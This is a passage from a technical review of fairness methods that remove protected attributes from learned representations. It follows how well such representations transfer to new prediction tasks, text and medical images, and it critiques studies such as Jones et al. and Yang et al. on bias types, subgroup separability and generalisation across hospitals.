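| Neurological claims | 63.3% | 81.4% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
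| Joint disease claims | 61.9% | 79.4% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| Miscellaneous claims | 50.0% | 78.4% | 61.9% | 61.9% |

On the first two tasks, a fully collapsed representation could do as well as the complete records, but on five of the other six, it could do no better than giving everyone the same answer. Testing reuse only on closely related tasks would therefore miss the problem.

### Less related tasks

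Pouget and colleagues trained five removal methods on the original label alone, with many settings for each. They then trained new classifiers on the resulting representations and compared them with classifiers trained on the full records. All five methods did reasonably well on closely related tasks, such as earnings and metabolic claims, but their trade-offs between accuracy and fairness were much worse on weakly related or unrelated tasks, such as weeks worked and miscellaneous claims.

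When Pouget and colleagues trained one of the methods, FARE, directly on each new label, it reached a reasonable balance of accuracy and fairness every time, so the new tasks were not too hard in themselves. The advantage of training on the new label rather than the original one was generally larger for less related tasks. FARE seemed best on the training task, but another method, sIPM-LFR, was as good or slightly better on others, including commuting time.

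On the health data, some of the supposedly fair representations gave a larger gap in positive predictions between age groups than a classifier trained on the full records with no attempt at fairness. One possible reason is that the baseline's own gap varied by task, from 36 points for the Charlson index to 17 for joint disease. A representation that cut the Charlson gap to 25 points would look successful on that training task, but could still allow a gap larger than 17 points for joint disease. If it had also lost the direct signs of joint disease, the new classifier would have to rely more on the remaining traces of age.

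The comparison with full records combines the effect of removing protected attributes with the effect of training the encoder to predict income. Even without any removal, an encoder trained to predict income might discard information about commuting because that information doesn't help with the prediction. To isolate the effect of removal, Pouget and colleagues would have needed to report that encoder's results separately on each new task.

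### Why reconstruction can help

An encoder must keep more than the answer to one task if a decoder also has to reconstruct the record from the representation. Pouget and colleagues tested this by training three of the methods to reconstruct the record instead of predicting the task label.

The clearest improvement was in FARE, which uses a decision tree. The tree sorts people into groups called leaves, and everyone in a leaf gets the same representation, the median of their records. The original method chooses splits to minimize:

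(1 − γ) × mixing of task labels within leaves + γ × (0.5 − mixing of protected groups within leaves)

It favors leaves in which people have the same income label but differ in sex, so two people with completely different jobs and working hours can share a leaf. The reconstruction version replaces the first term with the average squared distance between each person's record and the leaf's mean record. People in a leaf then resemble one another in many respects, which makes the leaf useful for many prediction tasks.

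This considerably improved results on weakly related tasks but worsened them on closely related ones. The improvement may not be due to reconstruction alone. The original version had at most 200 leaves, while Pouget and colleagues tried up to 12,800 in the new one, and a representation with more possible values can hold more detail. However, FARE generally can't compute its fairness guarantee with more than 200 leaves.

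For the other two methods, sIPM-LFR and CVIB, reconstruction slightly improved results on some tasks, including weeks worked, but did not make the representations useful for predicting miscellaneous claims. Reconstruction trains an encoder to keep whatever varies most in the records, and a new task may require different information.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, found a similar pattern on health records, with gender as the protected attribute. They moved encoders from predicting the Charlson index to predicting age. Most of the methods trained with the Charlson label had the lowest accuracy on the new task, and three of the six existing methods exceeded the permitted gender gap more often than on the original task.

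One of those three was the method of Madras and colleagues, which was also among the least accurate. But Luo and colleagues did not repeat the 2018 experiment. They trained the method with the task label because it performed much worse without the label in their tests, whereas Madras and colleagues had found that it transferred better without the label.

Luo and colleagues' own encoder learns by reconstruction and has to pass a test before release. They set aside some data, train a separate adversary, and calculate a confidence interval for the largest gap the adversary can produce. If the upper end exceeds the user's limit, the procedure returns no encoder. With the confidence level at 90%, the released encoders stayed within the limit at least 90% of the time. Adding the task label improved predictions only slightly, so in this case the more general representation predicted almost as well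 even on the original task. The guarantee assumes that the adversary is close to the best possible and that new people come from the same population.

### Training on many tasks

Another way to avoid collapse is to train on many tasks at once. *Learning Fair and Transferable Representations* (Oneto, Donini and colleagues, 2020) does this with exam results from 139 London schools, treating each school as a separate task and gender as the protected attribute. Its linear encoder must give girls and boys the same mean representation within each training school. LEACE enforces the same condition on text embeddings.

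The encoder was trained on all the schools but one, and only a final layer was fitted to the remaining school. Without the fairness condition, the error was 13.77 and the gap between girls' and boys' predictions was 0.088. With it, the error rose to 14.84 and the gap fell to 0.022. A linear version of Madras and colleagues' method had a larger error (16.43) than either, and its gap (0.044) was larger than the gap with the fairness condition.

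Oneto and colleagues also prove that the expected unfairness on a new task approaches the average on the training tasks as more training tasks are added. The proof assumes that the new task comes from the same source as the training tasks. Another London school fits that assumption well, but a very different task, such as predicting commuting time after training on income, might not.

The newest version of this approach trains on a very large number of artificial tasks. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) generate tables, pick a random column of each as the protected attribute, and use gradient reversal to remove information about it from the model's representations. At prediction time, the user gives the model labeled examples of the new task and marks the protected column. On 132 tasks from real data, the model reduced unfairness by 32%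 to 75% relative to the strongest comparable model, but lowered accuracy by 2% to 11%. The user receives a model that computes a new representation for each task, so nobody has to decide in advance what information to keep.

### What this means for text

Removal methods for text often use a task label too. Suppose an encoder learns to predict star ratings of electronics while an adversary learns to detect the reviewer's gender. The word "undercooked" is useless for predicting those ratings, so if it is even slightly more common in reviews by one gender, the encoder can remove it without making the predictions less accurate. A classifier that reuses the encoder on restaurant reviews then lacks an obvious sign of a bad meal, even though it still predicts star ratings. This loss can occur whether or not gender itself would have been useful on the new dataset, and it could cancel out the benefit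 of ignoring a misleading link between gender and rating.

The same kind of loss may be one reason Jin and colleagues' frozen encoders did worse at detecting abuse on a second dataset, but their experiment lacked the control needed to confirm it.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, compare removing protected attributes from text embeddings with and without task labels. They train an encoder to reduce the statistical dependence between the embedding and the protected attribute while preserving its dependence on the original embedding. An optional term also preserves dependence on the task label. Using the label helped, especially in the late stages of removal, where the remaining traces of the attribute are most entangled with the task. But they scored the embeddings on the same task whose label they had used, so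 even an embedding that kept only clues to a person's profession could do well.

Simai and colleagues used reconstruction without task labels and retained more information, even about the task itself. When they reduced gender prediction from BERT embeddings of biographies to about 56% (close to guessing), a classifier still identified the profession about 74% of the time. At the same level of gender prediction, Akbari and colleagues' method reached a profession accuracy of about 61% with profession labels and 56% without. This result makes it less likely that developers must choose between a representation that suits one task and one that suits many. But Simai and colleagues also judged each set of embeddings by a single task, so the result doesn't show how either kind of embedding performs on a second task.

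Fan and colleagues found no hidden damage to performance on unrelated tasks, but they tested LEACE, which uses no task label. Trustpilot reviews would allow a stricter test, since Hovy classified them by both sentiment and topic. Researchers could remove gender while training an encoder on sentiment, freeze the encoder, and train a new final layer to predict topic. They could then repeat the process without removing gender. If the first classifier predicted topic less well than the second, the difference would measure what removal had discarded.

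## Medical image classifiers trained on biased data and tested on unbiased data

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested transfer to different data, whereas most tests of reused representations changed the prediction task and kept the population the same. They deliberately biased sets of medical images, trained classifiers on them with and without removing protected attributes, and tested the classifiers on images without the added bias. Their experiments cover more combinations of dataset, attribute and bias than any of the text experiments so far.

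Removing protected attributes never helped when the training and test data had the same distribution. When the distribution changed, it helped with only one of three kinds of bias, and only where the patient's group was easy to detect. Removal often made the classifier much less accurate where the group was hard to detect.

### What carries over from images to text

The argument for removing protected attributes is the same for images as for text, except that the classifier predicts a diagnosis instead of a star rating. Medical image collections also include patients' sex, age and sometimes race, so researchers can compare many attributes using the same network.

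The sizes of the effects on images do not carry over to text. Removal sometimes lowered accuracy by tens of points on the images, but by at most a few points on Trustpilot reviews and on Elazar and Goldberg's tweets. One likely reason is that removal was stronger on the images. Jones and colleagues gave their main adversary a weight of 1, while Li and colleagues used 0.001, although weights are only roughly comparable between models.

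### The proof

Jones and colleagues begin with a proof that applies to any kind of input. They divide the input into *task features*, which result from the condition the classifier should detect, and *group features*, which result from the protected attribute. In a photograph of a mole, the mole is a task feature and the colour of the surrounding skin is a group feature. In a review, "awful" would be a task feature and "my husband" a group feature.

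They call a dataset *unbiased* if group features don't help to predict the label once the task features are known. Removal means marginal independence here. The proof then has five steps:

1. A well-trained ordinary classifier keeps the features that help to predict the label and ignores the rest. This is an assumption.
2. If the training data are unbiased, group features don't help, so the ordinary classifier already ignores them. Removal therefore changes something only if the training data are biased.
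3. A representation that is independent of the group can depend only on task features.
4. Removal therefore discards whatever the group features add. It costs nothing only if they add nothing on the test data, which means that the test data are unbiased.
5. If the training and test data have the same distribution, both are biased or both are unbiased. Removal then either changes nothing or costs something.

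The fourth step uses a standard rule for splitting up information:

information in all features about the label = information in task features + extra information in group features once task features are known

Removal leaves at most the first term. In the earlier example with women's and men's reviews, the second term is positive on the training website and zero on the website where gender and rating are no longer linked. Zhao and Gordon's limit gives a minimum error when base rates differ. This result also covers other kinds of bias, but it doesn't show how much performance is lost.

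### Gaps in the proof

The third step is not true in general. The parity rule from the earlier example is independent of gender on the training data, but it uses gender to determine which wording cues to flip.

A representation can even use group features and still hide the group without losing accuracy. Suppose "sick" appears in every positive review by younger people, every negative review by older people, and no other reviews. An encoder needs to detect age to interpret the word. But if half of each group's reviews are positive, a representation that stores only the intended meaning predicts every rating correctly and reveals nothing about age. Removing age information therefore doesn't reduce accuracy here, even though the data are biased by the paper's definition.

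The second step has a similar problem, because task features can reveal the group. Parikh and colleagues make this point about diseases that are more common in one group. If the wording in the worked example always matched the rating, gender would add nothing to the prediction and the data would count as unbiased. But someone could still guess the author's gender correctly 80% of the time from the wording alone, so there would still be gender information to remove.

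The conclusion still follows from a different argument. Suppose the ordinary representation contains only the best possible estimate of each label's probability. We can calculate the same estimate from any other representation that keeps all the information about the label, so that representation reveals at least as much about gender. Therefore, on identically distributed data, no representation can hide what the ordinary one reveals about gender without losing information about the label.

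Real encoders keep more information than this. Li and colleagues used adversarial training to hide much of the information about a Trustpilot reviewer's country without making the predicted ratings worse, probably because the baseline had stored details about country that it didn't need.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that removal might still help classifiers that are poorly trained or have too little data, by acting as a regulariser. They doubt this matters much for large models trained on large datasets, but it could well matter for Li and colleagues' tagger.

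### Three kinds of bias

The experiments distinguish a patient's true condition from the label in the dataset. Group features can become useful for predicting the label in three ways. Jones and colleagues created each bias by altering half of the positive cases in one group (Group 1) and leaving the other group unchanged.

| Kind of bias | What differs between groups | Medical example | Text equivalent | Change to half of Group 1's positive cases |
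|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | How the same condition appears in the input | One group gets its scans at a later stage of disease | Younger and older people use different words for the same satisfaction | Made the images less sharp |
| Prevalence | How common the condition is | One group has worse access to healthcare and more disease | Women on one website are satisfied more often than men | Deleted the images |
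| Annotation | How the same condition is labeled | Reports in some languages yield less accurate labels | Annotators mark harmless tweets in African American English as abusive | Labeled the patients as healthy |

Most of the text experiments in which the link between group and label changed used prevalence bias, as did Makar and D'Amour's X-ray test. The hate speech datasets probably contain annotation bias.

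A developer can't always tell from the data alone which kind of bias is present. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, argue that opposing causal explanations can fit the same dataset equally well but require different treatment. For example, if women give more five-star ratings than men, they may be more satisfied or may rate the same experience more generously. A developer who wants to measure satisfaction should keep the difference in the first case and correct for it in the second.

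### How easily a classifier can detect the group

Bias in one group's data can affect a classifier differently depending on how much the input reveals about group membership. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) measured how much images reveal by training networks to predict each attribute from them. The table gives the networks' AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

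| Dataset | Images | Sex | Age (under 60 or not) | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA | Retina | 0.642 | 0.812 | – |
| HAM10000 | Skin | 0.723 | 0.803 | – |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Skin | – | – | 0.891 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-ray | 0.980 | 0.920 | 0.936 |
| MIMIC | Chest X-ray | 0.986 | 0.930 | 0.951 |

Protected attributes also vary in how easily they can be predicted from text. Gender is easy to predict from biographies that include pronouns but hard to predict from Yelp reviews, and dialect is much easier to predict from tweets than age is.

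A classifier's prediction is in effect a weighted average over the groups:

P(label | image) = P(label | image, Group 0) × P(Group 0 | image) + P(label | image, Group 1) × P(Group 1 | image)

Suppose the groups are equally large and half of the ill patients in Group 1 are mislabeled as healthy. If the classifier can detect the group, it gives a clearly ill patient a 50% chance of a positive label in Group 1 and a 100% chance in Group 0. If it can't, it gives every clearly ill patient in both groups a 75% chance, so it diagnoses all of them.

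The 2023 experiments fit this account. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker mislabeled 25% of Group 1's positive cases in the training data, then tested the classifiers on correctly labeled data. Accuracy did not fall significantly for any of the five combinations in which the AUROC for detecting the group was below 0.9. As the group became easier to detect, accuracy fell further for Group 1, while Group 0 was mostly unaffected.

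*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a later study of breast density in mammograms, reports that the true positive rate for the largest detectable group fell only slightly when researchers used correct validation labels to choose the threshold for a positive prediction. When they used biased labels, that group's rate fell to 0.518, and the rates for the other two groups fell by about 0.10. A developer of an abuse classifier could have the same problem after choosing a threshold on comments with the same annotation errors as the training data.

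### The experiment

Jones and colleagues used the same five datasets and eleven dataset-attribute combinations for their removal experiments. For each combination they made four training sets, one unaltered and one with each kind of bias. On each set they trained an ordinary classifier, one with an adversary that enforced marginal independence, and one with an adversary that enforced conditional independence. They repeated each training run five times, for a total of 660 runs. All the classifiers used ResNet-18, a fairly small image network.

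The test images were always unaltered. The sizes below are for the marginal adversary, and they are approximate because the results for Group 0 and Group 1 appear as charts.

| Training data | Best results of removal | Largest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | No change | About 20 points |
| Presentation bias | Gains of less than 5 points for Group 1 | About 10 points |
| Prevalence bias | Little or no gain | 30 points or more |
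| Annotation bias | Little or no gain | 30 points or more |

The gains under presentation bias occurred where the group was easy to detect, and the losses were greatest where it was hard to detect. The relationship was fairly strong when results were averaged over the three kinds of bias. Among the 55 possible pairs of the eleven combinations, the combination with the more detectable group had the better result for Group 0 in 44 pairs and for Group 1 in 43. Results for the conditional adversary showed the same pattern and were no better overall.

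The paper's explanation is that an adversary can remove a strong, distinct signal of the group without disturbing much else. When the signal is weak, it may be mixed up with signs of disease, so the encoder loses both.

But the type of image could also explain the pattern. All six combinations with an AUROC above 0.9 use chest X-rays, and all five below 0.9 use pictures of skin or retinas. The datasets also differ in many other ways, including size, and PAPILA is the smallest. An adversary might work better on large sets of X-rays. Jones and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by making the same group harder to detect in one dataset, for example by cropping or masking parts of the images.

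### How far the results support removal

Removal succeeded only on a form of presentation bias that suits it unusually well. Only images of ill patients in Group 1 were less sharp, so blur was a clue to both disease and group. Adversarial training to hide the group therefore also discourages the encoder from using blur as a sign of disease. The closest text equivalent would be a phone signature that appears only under women's positive reviews. An encoder can't as easily discard real differences in how people express satisfaction, because they are part of the text's meaning.

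The adversaries also always targeted the group whose data the researchers had altered. Developers rarely know which group's data is biased, and *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that the choice of groups can "make or break" methods for reducing bias.

The prevalence bias in Jones and colleagues' experiment was mild, since deleting half the positive cases in Group 1 only halves the odds of disease in that group. In the worked example, the odds of a positive review were 16 times as high for women as for men, and in Makar and D'Amour's training data the odds of pneumonia were 81 times as high. The ordinary classifier in Jones and colleagues' experiment therefore had much less to gain from relying on the group, so removal had less to correct, and the result is weak evidence about what removal does when the link between group and label is stronger.

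The failure under annotation bias is harder to explain. According to the weighted-average formula, hiding an easily detected group should have made the classifier treat mislabeled patients like everyone else and diagnose more of them correctly. A newer study, *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), tested models that outline structures in images. Methods that suppressed information about the group also did not outperform ordinary training on biased labels, and they could lower performance without helping anyone. Xia and colleagues had slightly more success with the equivalent problem in text when they hid dialect from a classifier trained on the Founta tweets.

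Part of the reason may be that, as in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, the classifiers kept some information about the group while losing useful information. Jones and colleagues chose settings at which the adversary did no better than guessing the most common group, but they do not report using a separate probe to check whether the group could still be predicted.

The test on unaltered images covers only half of the proof, the case where both datasets are supposed to be unbiased. In the other half, classifiers are trained and tested on data with the same added bias, and the proof predicts that removal lowers performance. Parikh and colleagues tested that case on chest X-rays. They found a small drop in performance, which fits the prediction but is far smaller than the losses in the 2024 experiments. Removal also narrowed the gap in error rates between women and men. For fluid in the lungs,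 the gap fell from 0.10 to 0.05 with marginal independence and to 0.02 with conditional independence.

### Tests across real hospitals

When researchers add bias artificially, they know what changed between the training and test data, but real hospitals differ in many ways at once. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 classifiers on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested them on five collections from elsewhere in the United States and from Spain and Vietnam. They compared ordinary training with five other methods, two of which used an adversary, one to enforce marginal independence and the other conditional independence.

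This study mainly tested whether fairness transfers to new datasets. Yang and colleagues measured how much more often a classifier missed disease in one group than in another. They also trained a probe on each encoder's representations to predict age, race, sex, or sex and race together.

On the Boston data, classifiers whose representations encoded more about a patient's group also had larger fairness gaps. The correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.82 in the five examples the paper highlights. For classifiers trained to detect an enlarged heart, ordinary training led to a gap of about 20 points between patients aged 18–40 and 80–100. Some of the other methods, including the marginal adversary, could close this gap with similar overall AUROC.

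Classifiers that were more accurate in Boston were consistently more accurate on the outside data, but a small fairness gap in Boston was a much less reliable sign of a small gap elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between the fairness gaps in Boston and on the outside data ranged from 0.98 to −0.50. It was negative in five combinations and only weakly positive in three.

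One reason is that changing hospitals can affect groups differently. In a separate example, a classifier trained on CheXpert had almost no gap between women and men on that dataset. On the Boston data, the share of ill patients it called healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. Equalizing error rates on CheXpert would not have prevented this.

Yang and colleagues then asked how a developer with only the Boston data should choose a classifier for use elsewhere. They excluded classifiers with much lower accuracy and compared eight selection rules across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the classifier whose representation revealed least about the group led to smaller average gaps on outside data than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Of the six training methods, the marginal adversary had the smallest average gap outside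 Boston.

This is good evidence that removal can make fairness transfer better, but the reported p-values, as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, exaggerate its strength. The test that Yang and colleagues used could not produce a p-value below about 10⁻²⁴ from a comparison of 42 results with 42 others. They probably calculated the p-values from their 1,000 random resamples of those results, and drawing more resamples would have made the values even smaller. The 42 combinations are also not independent, because they share the same few datasets and classifiers.

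Yang and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Jones and colleagues. Chest X-rays clearly reveal age, sex and race, and Jones and colleagues also had the best results with removal when images clearly revealed the protected attribute. But the two studies measured different outcomes. Yang and colleagues show that removal can narrow the difference between groups while keeping accuracy acceptable, but they do not show that it makes a classifier more accurate at a new hospital.

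As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, their correlations also don't show that encoding an attribute causes unfairness. Parikh and colleagues argue that some encoding is necessary when disease is more common in one group, and recommend limiting it to what accurate prediction requires rather than trying to eliminate it.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, provide more direct evidence. They used LEACE to remove sex, race and age from the embeddings of recent medical image models, then trained new classifiers on the edited embeddings. Without erasure, classifiers using BiomedCLIP embeddings mistakenly labeled ill patients under 40 as healthy 16.7 percentage points more often than ill patients in the largest age group. Erasure reduced this gap to 5.4 points and lowered AUROC by about 0.02. With another model, RAD-DINO, the gap fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points.

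After erasure, a nonlinear probe could still identify sex from RAD-DINO's embeddings almost perfectly. Erasure also did not protect against a privacy attack that infers whether a patient's images were in the classifier's training data. For a flexible classifier on RAD-DINO, the attack's AUROC was 0.907 before erasure and 0.913 afterwards. Training a simpler classifier reduced it to 0.694 with no loss of diagnostic performance. Askari and Golnari fitted and tested the erasure on CheXpert alone, so the narrower age gap may not hold at another hospital.
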